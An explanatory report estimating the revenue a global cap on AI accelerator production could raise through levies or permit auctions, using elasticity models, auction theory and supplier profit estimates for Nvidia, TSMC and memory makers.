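# How much revenue a global cap on AI chips could raise, and what it would have to pay for

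## What is being estimated

An AI accelerator is a computer chip built to train or run artificial-intelligence models, such as Nvidia's B200 or Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Training a leading model takes thousands of accelerators working together, and only a handful of firms can make them, so people who want to slow AI development often focus on controlling the chips. A global cap would be an agreed limit on how many accelerators the world may produce in a year. No such cap exists. If governments agreed on one and set it low enough to matter, buyers would compete for fewer chips, and the price would rise further above the cost of making them. Governments could then claim part of the difference for a public fund. How much this would raise, and whether it would pay for the compensation and inspection a cap would need, depends first on who earns what from a chip today.

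### Who is paid for an accelerator

The designer draws up the chip and usually puts its name on it. Nvidia and AMD design accelerators and sell them to others. Google designs its TPUs with Broadcom, and Amazon designs a line called Trainium, both mainly for their own data centres. All of them have their processors made by a foundry, nearly always the Taiwanese firm TSMC, which prints the circuits on silicon wafers and cuts the wafers into pieces called dies. Three memory makers, SK hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked and sits beside the processor. Advanced packaging then joins dies and memory into one module, mostly through a TSMC process named CoWoS. Finally, a cloud operator such as Microsoft or Amazon installs the accelerators and rents out their computing time or uses them for its own models.

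These firms depend on accelerators to very different degrees. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing hardware, estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply (by value) in 2025, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor dies. The rest of those dies went into other products, such as phones. So under a cap, TSMC's wafer plants would still have plenty of other customers, but HBM and packaging lines would have few. HBM and packaging are also the parts of the supply chain that have grown fastest. Industry estimates used by Epoch AI put CoWoS capacity at roughly 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. At that rate, a cap frozen at one year's output would be far below what the industry would otherwise produce within a year or two.

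### Rent, margin and premium

In economics, rent is income beyond the minimum suppliers would need to keep supplying something. If a hypothetical chip costs $25 to make and sells for $100, suppliers earn $75 per chip before any cap, which is the existing margin. If a cap then raises the price to $150 while the production cost stays the same, someone collects another $50 per chip. The scarcity premium is that $50 multiplied by the number of chips still sold.

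Part of the $125 above production cost repays the designer for years of research, and the foundry and memory makers for their factories, so it is not rent. Suppose this part is $20 per chip, though it looks like profit in any single year. A government could take the full $125 this year, because the design and factories already exist and suppliers would lose nothing more by selling at production cost. But nobody would then pay for the next design or factory, so future supply would shrink.

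Quantities matter as much as prices. Suppose suppliers sell 1,000 of these chips without a cap and 600 with one, and the total bill for research and factories stays the same:

| | No cap, 1,000 chips | Cap, 600 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Price per chip | $100 | $150 |
| Existing margin, all chips | $75,000 | $45,000 |
| Scarcity premium | none | $30,000 |
| Research and factories | $20,000 | $20,000 |
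| Rent | $55,000 | $55,000 |

The total is the same before and after the cap only because of how the example is set up, and a real cap could raise or lower it. Nobody earned the scarcity premium before the cap, but if the public fund takes all $30,000 of it, the suppliers keep $45,000, down from $75,000, and they will ask for compensation for the difference.

Real chips add two complications. The $25 figure treats the whole supply chain as a single company, but Nvidia's costs include the profits of TSMC and the memory makers, so the chain's existing margin is larger than Nvidia's accounts alone would suggest. Also, if new chips become scarce, cloud operators can charge more for time on accelerators that are already running, and a charge on new production would not capture that gain.

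### Two ways to collect

A levy is a charge per chip, or per dollar of chip sales, paid to a public fund. In the invented market, if no seller had power over the price, a levy of $50 per chip would take the whole scarcity premium. Buyers would still pay $150, because the cap fixes the number of chips, and sellers would keep $100. But officials would have to know the size of the premium in advance. If they set the levy too low, sellers keep the rest of the premium, and if they set it too high, output drops below the cap. A dominant seller like Nvidia might cut output even at a modest levy, since it can raise the price by selling less. A charge per dollar of sales would also miss chips that are never sold, such as the TPUs Google installs in its own data centres.

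A quota auction is the sale of permits, each of which allows the production or purchase of a fixed amount of accelerator capacity. The bidding sets the permit price, so officials don't have to guess it. Competing cloud operators would pay up to $50 for a permit to buy one of the invented chips if the chip itself still cost $100. But Nvidia also knows that permit holders value the chip at $150, and could raise its own price. If it raised the price by $30, bids for permits would fall by about $30. The fund's revenue therefore depends on who has to hold the permits and who bargains better. If chip designers bid instead of buyers, bids could also be low because there would be only four serious bidders, the companies that use nearly all the HBM and packaging.

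### Counting chips or counting capacity

A cap can limit the number of chips or their total computing capacity, and the choice changes the price of a chip. Capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia accelerator released in 2022. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, sets one H100-equivalent at 990 trillion arithmetic operations per second on 16-bit numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, or some $31,000 each.

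Suppose a new accelerator does the work of 2.5 H100s. Under a cap of one million chips, makers can sell a million of the new model, which adds 2.5 million H100-equivalents to the world's stock. Every chip counts equally toward this cap, so makers will drop their weaker models and pack as much capacity as they can into each module. Under a cap of one million H100-equivalents, they can sell only 400,000 of the new model. Because less capacity is available, buyers pay more for each H100-equivalent, so the price per chip is much higher than under the first cap, but far fewer chips are sold. The gap between the two caps widens with each generation, because better designs add more capacity under a cap on chips but leave memory makers and packagers with fewer modules to work on under a cap on capacity.

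Both units are imperfect. The treaty draft's unit measures processing speed and ignores memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same processing speed as the H100, so it counts as exactly one H100-equivalent, although its larger and faster memory lets it run many models faster. Under such a capacity cap, makers would probably compete on memory. American export policy has mixed the two units. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a rule that uses processing performance and memory bandwidth to define which chips companies may sell to China, but limits sales of each product to half the number of chips shipped to customers in the United States. Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) reported talk of a further limit per customer, with AMD's similar MI325 counting toward the same 75,000. These limits apply to one country's purchases, so makers can sell the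 chips that China cannot buy to other customers. They could not make up lost sales this way under a global cap on production.

### Who has proposed limits on production

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) recounts that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development of frontier models in September 2026. President Trump rejected a slowdown within days, saying that America must stay ahead of China. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the executive who proposed the slower pace concedes that a verifiable limit between the two countries may not be achievable. That debate was about the pace of AI development in general. Detailed plans for chips come from researchers and campaigners, most of whom want to monitor production more than cap it.

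Under Article VI of the treaty draft, a new international agency would track every accelerator from fabrication through high-bandwidth memory (HBM), packaging and sale to installation in a declared data centre. Production would stop only at plants the agency could not monitor. Member states would fund the agency conventionally, through assessed contributions on a scale derived from the United Nations' own, with a floor and a ceiling, and could add voluntary contributions for safety research. The draft's first eleven articles, which contain all the duties on chips, training and research, do not include a levy, an auction or compensation for chip firms.

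Such a treaty might well make accelerators cheaper. It bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a size that leading models passed some time ago, so it removes a large part of the demand while leaving production lawful. There would then be no scarcity premium to collect. The draft also restricts research into faster or more efficient AI chips. If a cap came with such a ban, chip designs would stop improving, so the distinction between counting chips and counting capacity would matter less. Suppliers would also have less research spending to recover, so more of their existing margin would become rent.

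Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a similar agreement led by the United States and China. They too would track new chips and let production continue. They also consider decommissioning the whole supply chain, after which a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild it. They choose the more permissive version to balance safety against political difficulty. In their main text, they accept that the agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they give no figure.

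Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, go further and include production quotas among the tools for a pause in AI development. They present quotas as a way to define how much computing power reaches the market and who may produce it. Revenue depends on how manufacturers get their quotas. If governments hand them out free, the manufacturers sell fewer chips at a higher price and keep the whole premium. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) instead limits the computation companies use. Its tradable allowances would also cover chips already in service, which a production cap would not.

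The proposal closest to a revenue-raising cap is Plan A, the scenario and set of recommendations in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In the scenario, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips and send them only to data centres that both can inspect. Rodriguez and Cox describe how nations then use cap-and-trade in computing power to hold economic growth to one doubling a year, with the proceeds going to a citizens' dividend. In their survey *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) cite the same mechanism, a quota auction in which total production of computing power is limited, tradable permits are sold to the highest bidder, and the revenue is paid out to the public.

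Plan A also provides for the possibility that buyers switch to consumer chips. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its own agreement, an H100 has only three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so a high enough price for accelerators could send some buyers to gaming chips. If consumer production looked likely to reach about twice its current level, Plan A would consider permits for those chips too, or a redesign that makes them useless for training AI, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

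### No ready-made figure

There may be no published estimate of the rent from a global production cap. The closest figure is Plan A's dividend, which in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. Paying it to every American would cost around $8.5 trillion in the first year, more than a quarter of current US annual output. These amounts are for a hypothetical economy in which AI does most white-collar work and output grows by double- or even triple-digit percentages a year, so they don't indicate what a cap would raise from today's chip market.

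The estimate therefore has to come from indirect evidence. Company accounts show the existing margin, and engineers' cost models show what a chip costs to make. The scarcity premium can be estimated from prices in past shortages and studies of how buyers respond when computing power gets more expensive. Earlier levies and auctions give an idea of how much a government manages to keep. All of this evidence comes from conditions unlike a cap. In a shortage, for example, buyers can put off a purchase because they expect more supply to arrive, which they could not expect under a lasting cap.

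## What economic theory says about the size of the rent

In the invented market of 1,000 chips, a 40% cut in output raised the price from $100 to $150, and the scarcity premium equaled the margin suppliers lost. How much a cut actually raises the price depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage fall in the quantity buyers want when the price rises by 1%. The invented market has an elasticity of about 1.26. For the same cut, a lower elasticity would have made the premium larger than the suppliers' loss, and a higher one would have made it smaller.

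### From a cut in output to a premium

Call the elasticity e and suppose it is the same at every price. The quantity buyers want is then proportional to the price raised to the power −e. If a cap reduces output to a share s of its former level, the price has to rise by some factor r until buyers want only that share. So r<sup>−e</sup> = s, which gives r = s<sup>−1/e</sup>. The price of each chip goes up by r − 1 times the old price, and suppliers still sell a share s of the chips. As a fraction of the industry's former revenue:

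premium = s × (s<sup>−1/e</sup> − 1)

Suppose the cap halves output. If e is 1, the price doubles and the premium is 0.5 × (2 − 1), or 50% of former revenue. If e is 0.7, buyers are more reluctant to give up chips, so the price rises to 2.7 times its old level and the premium is about 85%. If e is 1.5, the price rises to only 1.59 times its old level and the premium is 29%.

Suppliers lose the margin on the chips they no longer sell. If m is the margin as a share of the price, this loss is m × (1 − s) of former revenue. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended in October 2026, so 0.75 is a reasonable value for m. Halving output then costs suppliers 37.5% of former revenue. The premium equals that loss when e is about 1.24, and at any higher elasticity it is too small to repay suppliers in full.

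| Elasticity | Price after output halves (from $100) | Premium, % of former revenue | Premium minus lost margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | $269 | 85% | +47% |
| 1.0 | $200 | 50% | +12.5% |
| 1.24 | $175 | 37.5% | 0 |
| 1.5 | $159 | 29% | −8% |
| 2.0 | $141 | 21% | −17% |

Research spending drops out of this comparison as long as suppliers spend the same amount with and without the cap.

The break-even elasticity is ln(1/s) divided by ln(1 + m(1 − s)/s). It doesn't vary much with the depth of the cap, falling from 1.32 for a 10% cut in output to 1.12 for a 90% cut. If the fund also had to cover the losses of TSMC and the memory makers, m would be the margin of the whole supply chain. If that margin were 85%, the break-even elasticity for a halving of output would drop to 1.13.

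A tighter cap can raise less money. When e is above 1, buyers spend less in total as the price rises, so the premium eventually shrinks as the cap tightens. At e = 1.5, the premium peaks at 38% of former revenue, when the cap removes about 81% of output. When e is below 1, the formula makes the premium grow without limit as output approaches zero, which can't happen in a real market because buyers have limited budgets.

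That failure comes from assuming a constant elasticity. If demand is linear instead, buyers become more sensitive as the price rises, and e is the elasticity only at the starting price. Halving output at e = 1 then raises the price by 50% instead of 100%, and the premium is 25% of former revenue instead of 50%. The break-even elasticity falls from 1.24 to 0.67. So even an accurate measurement of elasticity at today's prices would leave a lot of uncertainty about the revenue from a deep cap, which depends on how buyers behave at much higher prices.

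### Why a profit-maximising seller leaves no surplus

Suppose one company controls the whole supply and, before any cap, sells 1,000 chips at the price that earns it the most profit. It could have sold only 500 at a higher price but chose not to, so selling 500 must earn less. Under a cap of 500, the company's profit and the fund's revenue together can't exceed the profit on 500 chips, which is less than the company earned before. To compensate the company in full, the fund would have to spend all its revenue and find more money elsewhere. This argument doesn't assume constant elasticity or any particular demand curve.

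The Lerner rule gives the price such a company would choose. If the company raises its price by 1%, it earns about 1% more on the chips it still sells but loses e% of its sales, where e is the elasticity of demand. Each lost sale would have earned the margin m, so the gain and the loss balance when e × m = 1. A margin of 75% therefore implies an elasticity of about 1.33. At that elasticity, halving the invented market's output raises the price to $168 and creates a premium of $34,100, while suppliers lose $37,500 in margin on the chips they no longer sell. Even if the fund captured the whole premium, it would be $3,400 short of covering that loss.

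The rule also means that a single seller would never settle on a price where the elasticity is below 1, because it could raise the price and take in more money while making fewer chips. So if studies of buyers find an elasticity below 1, something other than profit on today's sales must be holding prices down, and a cap could raise more money than suppliers lose.

### Reasons to think prices are below that level

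Competition is one such restraint. Nvidia's margin reflects how buyers respond when Nvidia alone raises its price, and some of them would switch to AMD or Google. Under a global cap, those chips would be scarce too. Demand for accelerators as a whole must therefore be less elastic than demand for Nvidia's, so 1.33 is probably too high for the market. In the textbook model where rivals each decide how many chips to make, a seller's margin equals its market share divided by the market's elasticity. If Nvidia had 80% of sales, for example, its 75% margin would imply a market elasticity of about 1.07. Halving everyone's output would then create a premium worth 46% of former revenue, while the profit lost on chips no longer sold would be at most 37.5%. The cap would in effect restrict output as a cartel does, and the fund could keep the extra profit.

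Waiting lists are more direct evidence. Martin (2026), in *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*, reports that customers' forecasts pointed to Nvidia's revenue doubling next year, while the company expected growth of about 70% because its suppliers could not keep up. That would leave more than $100 billion of demand unmet. Companies that build systems with Nvidia's chips described delays of up to a year. A seller maximizing this year's profit would raise its price until the queue disappeared, since it would still sell every chip it could get. Nvidia has rationed its chips instead. According to The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia*, Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November 2026, closely monitored how the company divided chips among its cloud customers. Perhaps Nvidia wants to keep many cloud operators in business, or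 fears that higher prices would push them toward other chips. In either case, we can't use the Lerner rule to infer the elasticity of demand from Nvidia's margin.

A queue for chips makes the premium larger than the basic formula implies. If the forecasts are right, customers want about 18% more chips at the current price than Nvidia can deliver. With an elasticity of 1.33, the price would have to rise by 13% to bring demand down to supply. If a cap then halved output, the price would have to rise by 90% in total. The premium would be 45% of former revenue, enough to repay the 37.5% in lost margin and leave 7.5%. Part of that money would come from cloud operators who now get chips for less than the chips are worth, and they might ask for compensation too.

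It has become less clear how much of the queue reflects actual need. Customers who expect rationing have reason to overstate what they need. In late November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. The Chinese financial news agency 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026) relays The Information's finding that multi-year rental prices for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips fell by 30–40% within weeks. It attributes the fall partly to new American export controls, which left extra chips in the domestic market, and partly to expensive financing and delays in building data centres. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents out such chips, said prices for the large clusters used in training were still rising. So a queue may persist for some buyers while others already have more chips than they can use.

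Growing demand can also produce a surplus, depending on what the fund promises suppliers. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that Nvidia now expects revenue to grow by about 75% in its next fiscal year. Suppose buyers wanted 75% more chips at today's price, but a cap froze output at this year's level. With an elasticity of 1.33, the price would rise by 52%. Suppliers would sell as many chips as before, so the premium would equal 52% of this year's revenue. If governments guaranteed suppliers only this year's profit, the whole premium would be free for other uses. But suppliers would argue that they had lost next year's growth. The margin on the extra chips they could have sold would be 56% of this year's revenue, slightly more than the premium. If Nvidia already charges its most profitable price, growth therefore helps the fund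 only to the extent that governments refuse to pay for profits that companies expected but had not yet earned.

### How a dominant seller can empty an auction

A fund may receive far less than the money the cap creates. Suppose the elasticity is 1.33 and a government auctions 500 permits to cloud operators, one per chip. The operators would pay $168 for a chip, so if the seller still charged $100, they would bid up to $68 for a permit. But a single seller can raise its price to $168 and still sell all 500 chips. The permits are then worth almost nothing, and the seller keeps the $34,100. Holding the auction before the seller announces its price wouldn't help, because bidders would expect the increase and bid less.

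Krishna (1990), in *The Case of the Vanishing Revenues*, studied a government that auctions import quota licences for goods made by a monopolist. If the monopolist can charge separate prices at home and abroad, the licences never raise revenue. Even if traders can move goods between the two markets, the licences raise nothing as long as the quota isn't too far below the level of imports under free trade. A global cap on chips looks more like the first case, since there is no uncapped country where the same chips sell for less. Krishna concluded that existing estimates of revenue from quota auctions were too high because they assumed competition. Estimates that multiply the premium by the number of chips and credit the result to a public fund may also be too high for this reason.

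Competition from Nvidia's rivals should leave some revenue for the fund. If a permit is good for any company's accelerator, a buyer can go to AMD when Nvidia charges too much, so the sellers have to compete for permit holders. How much this helps is uncertain. *The Case of the Vanishing Revenues* (Krishna 1988), an earlier paper with the same main title, finds that in markets with a few competing sellers, auctioning licences beats giving them away only if the quota is quite restrictive. A mild cap could therefore impose the full cost of monitoring and raise hardly any auction revenue.

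New Zealand's auctions of import licences in the 1980s provide a partial test. *Tariffying auctions* (McAfee, Takacs and Vincent, 1999) used the bids to estimate what tariff would have had the same effect as each quota, then checked its model against the prices at which holders resold licences. The model's predictions did not match those prices. The paper suggests that the auction prices may have been too low, or the resale prices too high, to measure the true rent.

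### Making the chip designers bid

A government could instead require the chip designers to hold the permits. Each permit would then be worth more, because it would let a designer earn the full $143 between the $168 price and the $25 production cost, including the margin it had before the cap. An auction among many competing designers could collect nearly all of that $143, including the money they need for research, but the bids would probably be much lower with only four designers.

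*Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets* (Montero 2009) explains why the largest bidder in a permit auction has an incentive to buy fewer permits. It starts from a model in *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (Hahn 1984), which has one large polluter among many small ones and assumes that the government hands out permits free. The large company has a reason to manipulate the permit price unless it gets exactly as many permits as it would use in a competitive market. If it gets fewer, it buys less than it otherwise would in order to keep the price down. Every bidder in an auction starts with no permits, so the largest has a strong incentive to do the same.

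Montero shows that the largest bidder may even do best by staying out of the auction. Suppose a government offers 100 permits to one large company and a group of small ones. The large company values its first permit at $100 and each further permit at $1 less, and the group values its permits the same way. If everyone bids honestly, each side gets 50 permits at $50 and the fund collects $5,000. If the large company doesn't bid, the small ones get all 100 permits for nothing, because at any positive price they want fewer than 100. The large company then buys about 33 permits from them at $33 each. It pays about $1,100 instead of $2,500, and the saving more than makes up for having 17 fewer permits. The small companies keep the $1,100 and the fund gets nothing.

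Nvidia could not copy this tactic exactly. The other bidders, Google, AMD and Amazon, might prefer to make more of their own chips rather than resell permits to a competitor. But all four companies would gain from bidding low. Montero notes that when every winner pays the same price, even an auction with many bidders can end far below the competitive price, because a bidder that asks for fewer permits pays less for each one it wins.

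Montero proposes to fix this with rebates. Each bidder would pay only what its permits would have been worth to the others, so it would gain nothing by bidding below its true value. In the 100-permit example, the large company would pay $1,250 for its 50 permits instead of $2,500. The small companies would pay close to the full price, and the fund would collect about $3,750. When Montero simulated such an auction for five polluters on a Chilean river, the smallest got back $38 and a paper mill got back $577,913. For chips, most of the rebate would go to Nvidia. The method also fails to raise revenue if all the bidders collude, because they could let one company bid for the whole group and take every permit at a price of zero.

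Letting companies save permits for later years would also weaken a large buyer. In Montero's example of a permit market that runs for many years, a large buyer that started without any saved permits could push the opening price down by only about 4%, because small holders knew it would have to buy more later. But companies could also save chip permits for several years and then produce all the chips at once, which is probably what a cap is meant to prevent.

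Large permit holders don't always exercise market power. In the American market for sulphur permits, four companies received 43% of the permits for 1995–1999, and two studies that Montero reviews found no sign that they manipulated the price. But the government gave away nearly all of those permits and auctioned less than 3% a year, so the case provides little evidence about revenue.

### Levies and reserve prices

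Growiec and colleagues treat Plan A's sale of permits as equivalent to a tax on computing capital combined with a universal payment. They add that permits are harder to evade than an ordinary tax, because companies have to buy them before they build anything. That is an advantage, but permits are no longer equivalent to a tax when a single chip seller can raise its price until permits are worthless, since a tax would still collect money whatever the seller charged.

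A levy no larger than the premium need not raise the price buyers pay, because the cap already sets that price. Without a cap, a tax could raise prices. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that data-centre operators could pass the cost of a tax on computing power to AI developers and users.

This reasoning assumes that sellers keep supplying the full capped number, but a dominant seller may not. In the invented market with 500 chips at $168 each, the last chip adds only about $42 to a single seller's income, because selling it means accepting a slightly lower price on all the others. Each chip costs $25 to make, so if the levy is more than $17 per chip, the seller earns more by holding some back. With a levy of $50, it would sell only 231 chips, at $300 each. The fund would collect about $11,600, a third of the premium, and buyers would get fewer than half the chips the cap allows.

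A reserve price (a minimum bid for each permit) has the same limit. If the minimum is $17, the seller lowers its own price to $151, buyers still pay $168 in total, and the fund is guaranteed $8,500. If the minimum is $50, the seller prefers to leave most of the permits unsold. Buyers would also want the seller to commit to a binding price before they bid, because otherwise it could raise the price after they had paid for their permits.

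When there is a single seller, a levy on the value of sales works much better than a fixed charge per chip. If the rate is 40%, the last chip still brings the seller 60% of $42, which just covers its production cost, so it keeps selling all 500. The fund receives $67 per chip, almost the entire premium. The levy comes this close to the full premium only because the example assumes a constant elasticity and a seller that was already charging its most profitable price, but a percentage levy outperforms a fixed one whenever a single seller sets the price. A fixed charge makes each extra chip more expensive to supply, while a percentage levy also takes a share of what the seller gains by raising its price. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* also favours a percentage, because some computing power is worth more than the rest. A percentage levy would still miss most of Google's TPUs unless officials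 assigned them a value.

Governments could also offer the seller all 500 permits as a single lot for about $34,000. The fee would not depend on how many chips the seller sold, so it would have no reason to hold any back. But, as with a fixed levy, officials would have to estimate the premium first, and be willing to let the seller refuse and produce nothing.

| Method, with one seller and an elasticity of 1.33 | Chips sold | Total paid by buyers, per chip | Fund receives |
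|---|---|---|---|
| Permits auctioned to buyers, no reserve price | 500 | $168 | almost nothing |
| Reserve price or levy of $17 | 500 | $168 | $8,500 |
| Reserve price or levy of $50 | 231 | $300 | $11,600 |
| Levy of 40% of sales | 500 | $168 | $33,600 |
| All permits sold to the seller in one lot | 500 | $168 | $34,000 |

If sellers had no power over the price, an ordinary auction to buyers would also collect the full $34,100. The real market is somewhere between these extremes, since Nvidia has a few large rivals. It is hard to predict how that market would behave under a cap.

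Demand can also change faster than governments revise a levy. If chip prices followed a fall in rental prices like the one 财联社 reported, a fixed levy that took the whole premium in October could exceed it by December, and sellers would cut output below the cap. A percentage levy would shrink with the price, but at 40% it would still be too high. Officials would have to set either levy well below its limit and let sellers keep part of the premium when demand is high.

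## What suppliers earn now, from their accounts

So far the scarcity premium has been expressed as a percentage of the industry's former revenue. Converting it to dollars requires figures for what suppliers sell and earn today. Nvidia and TSMC publish most of these figures, but estimates of the other suppliers' profit from accelerators are partly guesswork.

### Nvidia

Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of that came from data centres. It spent about $29 billion on making what it sold, for a gross margin of 74.8%. After another $9.2 billion in research, administration and other operating expenses, its operating income was $77.5 billion. Net income is a worse guide to what chips earn, because it includes gains on Nvidia's shares in other companies. According to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter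 Fiscal 2027 Results*, those gains came to $15.9 billion in the quarter to April 2026 and pushed net income above operating income.

If Nvidia matched its sales from the quarter that ended in October for four quarters, it would bring in about $430 billion from data centres. A premium of 10% of former revenue would then be worth $43 billion a year. But Nvidia has not yet sold that much in a year. Its data-centre sales for the first three quarters of fiscal 2027, which ends in January 2027, add up to $272 billion, and sales in the third quarter were 21% higher than in the second.

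TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* reprints NVIDIA's forecast of $130 billion in total revenue, give or take 3%, for the next quarter, which has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13. At the same pace, 13 weeks would bring in about $121 billion, so growth from the October quarter would be 4% instead of 12%. Multiplying the $130 billion by four would overstate annual revenue by about $37 billion.

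### TSMC

*台积电法说会* (张) reports TSMC's third-quarter revenue as $46.7 billion, with a gross margin of 66.4% and an operating margin of 58.7%. Operating profit was therefore $27.4 billion for the quarter, or $110 billion a year at that rate. High-performance computing brought in 68% of revenue, or $31.8 billion, but that category includes ordinary server and PC processors and networking chips as well as accelerators. Nvidia spent less than $31.8 billion on making all its products in its own latest quarter, including memory, so a good part of TSMC's high-performance computing revenue must come from other customers.

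TSMC doesn't publish its profit on accelerators. If they account for half of its high-performance computing revenue, they bring in about $16 billion a quarter and, at the company's average margin, $37 billion a year in operating profit. Half may be too high, since Epoch AI estimates that the four main designers used about 12% of the most advanced dies in 2025, although that figure leaves out what the designers pay TSMC for packaging. At the same margin, every 10% of TSMC's total revenue that comes from accelerators adds $11 billion a year in operating profit.

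The average margin may also slightly understate the margin on these chips. TSMC is starting up its 2-nanometre process, which brought in 8% of wafer revenue and pulled down the company's gross margin. Most accelerators use the older 3- and 5-nanometre processes, which TSMC has had longer to improve.

### AMD, Broadcom and Google

AMD reports its accelerators together with its server processors, so its accounts show only their combined profit. Broadcom publishes a sales figure for AI chips, which covers its networking chips and the accelerators it designs with customers, such as Google's TPUs, but it doesn't report the profit on those sales separately. Google benefits from its TPUs mainly through lower computing costs, which don't appear in its accounts as profit from chips.

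A rough estimate for these companies depends on an assumed market share. If Nvidia makes 80% of the world's accelerator sales, the rest of the market is worth about $108 billion a year, counting TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips at what they would sell for. Nvidia's operating margin is 67%. If its rivals average 40%, because they have less power over prices, their operating profit would be $43 billion a year. Changing that margin by ten percentage points would change the profit by $11 billion.

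### Adding the profits together

Suppose a designer sells a chip for $100 after paying $10 to TSMC, $8 to a memory maker and $7 for other parts. TSMC spends $4 on its share of the work and the memory maker spends $3. The designer earns $75, TSMC $6 and the memory maker $5, for a total of $86. This total counts nothing twice, because it equals the buyer's $100 minus the $14 spent on other parts and on TSMC's and the memory maker's costs. Adding the three companies' revenues would give $118, which counts the $18 paid to TSMC and the memory maker twice.

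TSMC books its profit when it ships a chip, which can be months before Nvidia sells the finished system. Some of TSMC's latest profit therefore comes from chips that Nvidia will sell in a later quarter. Because the market is growing so fast, the total slightly overstates the profit on chips that buyers have received.

Estimating memory makers' profit from accelerators requires separate assumptions. At October's pace, Nvidia spends about $108 billion a year on making its data-centre products, and rivals with a 55% gross margin would spend about $49 billion. If a third of this combined spending goes to memory makers, and they keep 65% of it as operating profit, their operating profit from accelerators is about $34 billion a year.

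| Supplier | Operating profit of the whole company, per year | Part from accelerators, per year | How the part was estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $310 billion (disclosed) | $288 billion | Inferred from the data-centre share of revenue, at the company's average margin |
| TSMC | $110 billion (disclosed) | $37 billion | Inferred from half of high-performance computing, at the average margin |
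| AMD, Broadcom, Google, Amazon | not comparable | $43 billion | Assumed 20% of the market and a 40% margin |
| SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | not comparable | $34 billion | Assumed one third of designers' costs and a 65% margin |
| Total | | about $400 billion | |

The disclosed figures are the latest quarter multiplied by four. Nvidia accounts for more than 70% of the total, so an error in its row would matter more than errors in the other three. The assumptions are at least consistent with each other. TSMC and the memory makers would receive about $116 billion of the $157 billion that designers spend, which leaves $41 billion for circuit boards, cooling, assembly and everything else. The table omits the profits of the companies that supply this remainder, as well as Chinese designers such as Huawei, whose chips a global cap would have to cover.

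Operating profit is what remains after this year's research and overheads. Adding those expenses back on the same assumptions gives an existing margin of about $460 billion a year, or 85% of what buyers pay for accelerators. At that margin, the break-even elasticity for a halving of output is about 1.13, compared with 1.24 for Nvidia alone. Halving output would cost the supply chain up to $230 billion a year in lost margin at today's prices. The figure for Nvidia's data-centre business alone is about $160 billion, so a government that used only Nvidia's accounts would set aside too little for compensation.

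### Why Nvidia expects a lower margin

Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to 71–72% in the quarter that ends in January 2027. In August, on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), chief financial officer Colette Kress blamed "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and said that prices had risen more than the company expected. She thought the January quarter would be the low point, and that margins would settle at 72–73% in fiscal 2028, when price increases Nvidia had already arranged would take effect.

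The written commentary Nvidia published with those results only partly supports her. In it, Nvidia attributes the past year's improvement in the margin to newer products and forecasts a lower margin without giving a reason. It mentions memory in connection with purchase commitments and weak sales of consumer PCs. The company's quarterly report to the American securities regulator could contain more detail, but in November Nvidia put off filing it for some weeks instead of publishing it with the results as usual (Oreskovic, 2026, *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*).

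Her explanation is plausible. A fall in gross margin from 74.8% to 71.5% means that production costs rise from $25.20 to $28.50 per $100 of sales, or by 13%. If memory makes up a third of those costs, a 39% rise in its price would account for the whole increase. Apple also buys a great deal of memory, and its finance chief said that memory accounted for more than the whole drop in its adjusted gross margin (Scott, 2026, *Nvidia's (NASDAQ: NVDA) $390 Billion Memory Stockpile*).

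Memory may not be the only cause. Nvidia has just begun to sell Vera Rubin, its new generation of systems, which brought in $20 billion in the October quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). New hardware can be less profitable until production runs smoothly, as TSMC is finding with its 2-nanometre process. Nvidia's margin for the quarter was higher than the 73.5–74.5% Kress had forecast, perhaps because the company was still using memory it had bought at lower prices. It had built up $31.6 billion of inventory by late July.

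If memory prices explain the fall, about $4.3 billion a quarter moves from Nvidia to the memory makers. The supply chain still earns that money, but a fund that collected only from chip designers would miss it.

Profit per chip can also rise when the percentage margin falls. Suppose a system that used to sell for $100, at a profit of $74.80, now costs $28.50 to make. If Nvidia raises the price to $103.60, its margin is 72.5% and its profit is $75.10. Kress expected memory to become even more expensive next year. If Nvidia can keep its percentage margin as costs rise, its profit per system will grow too.

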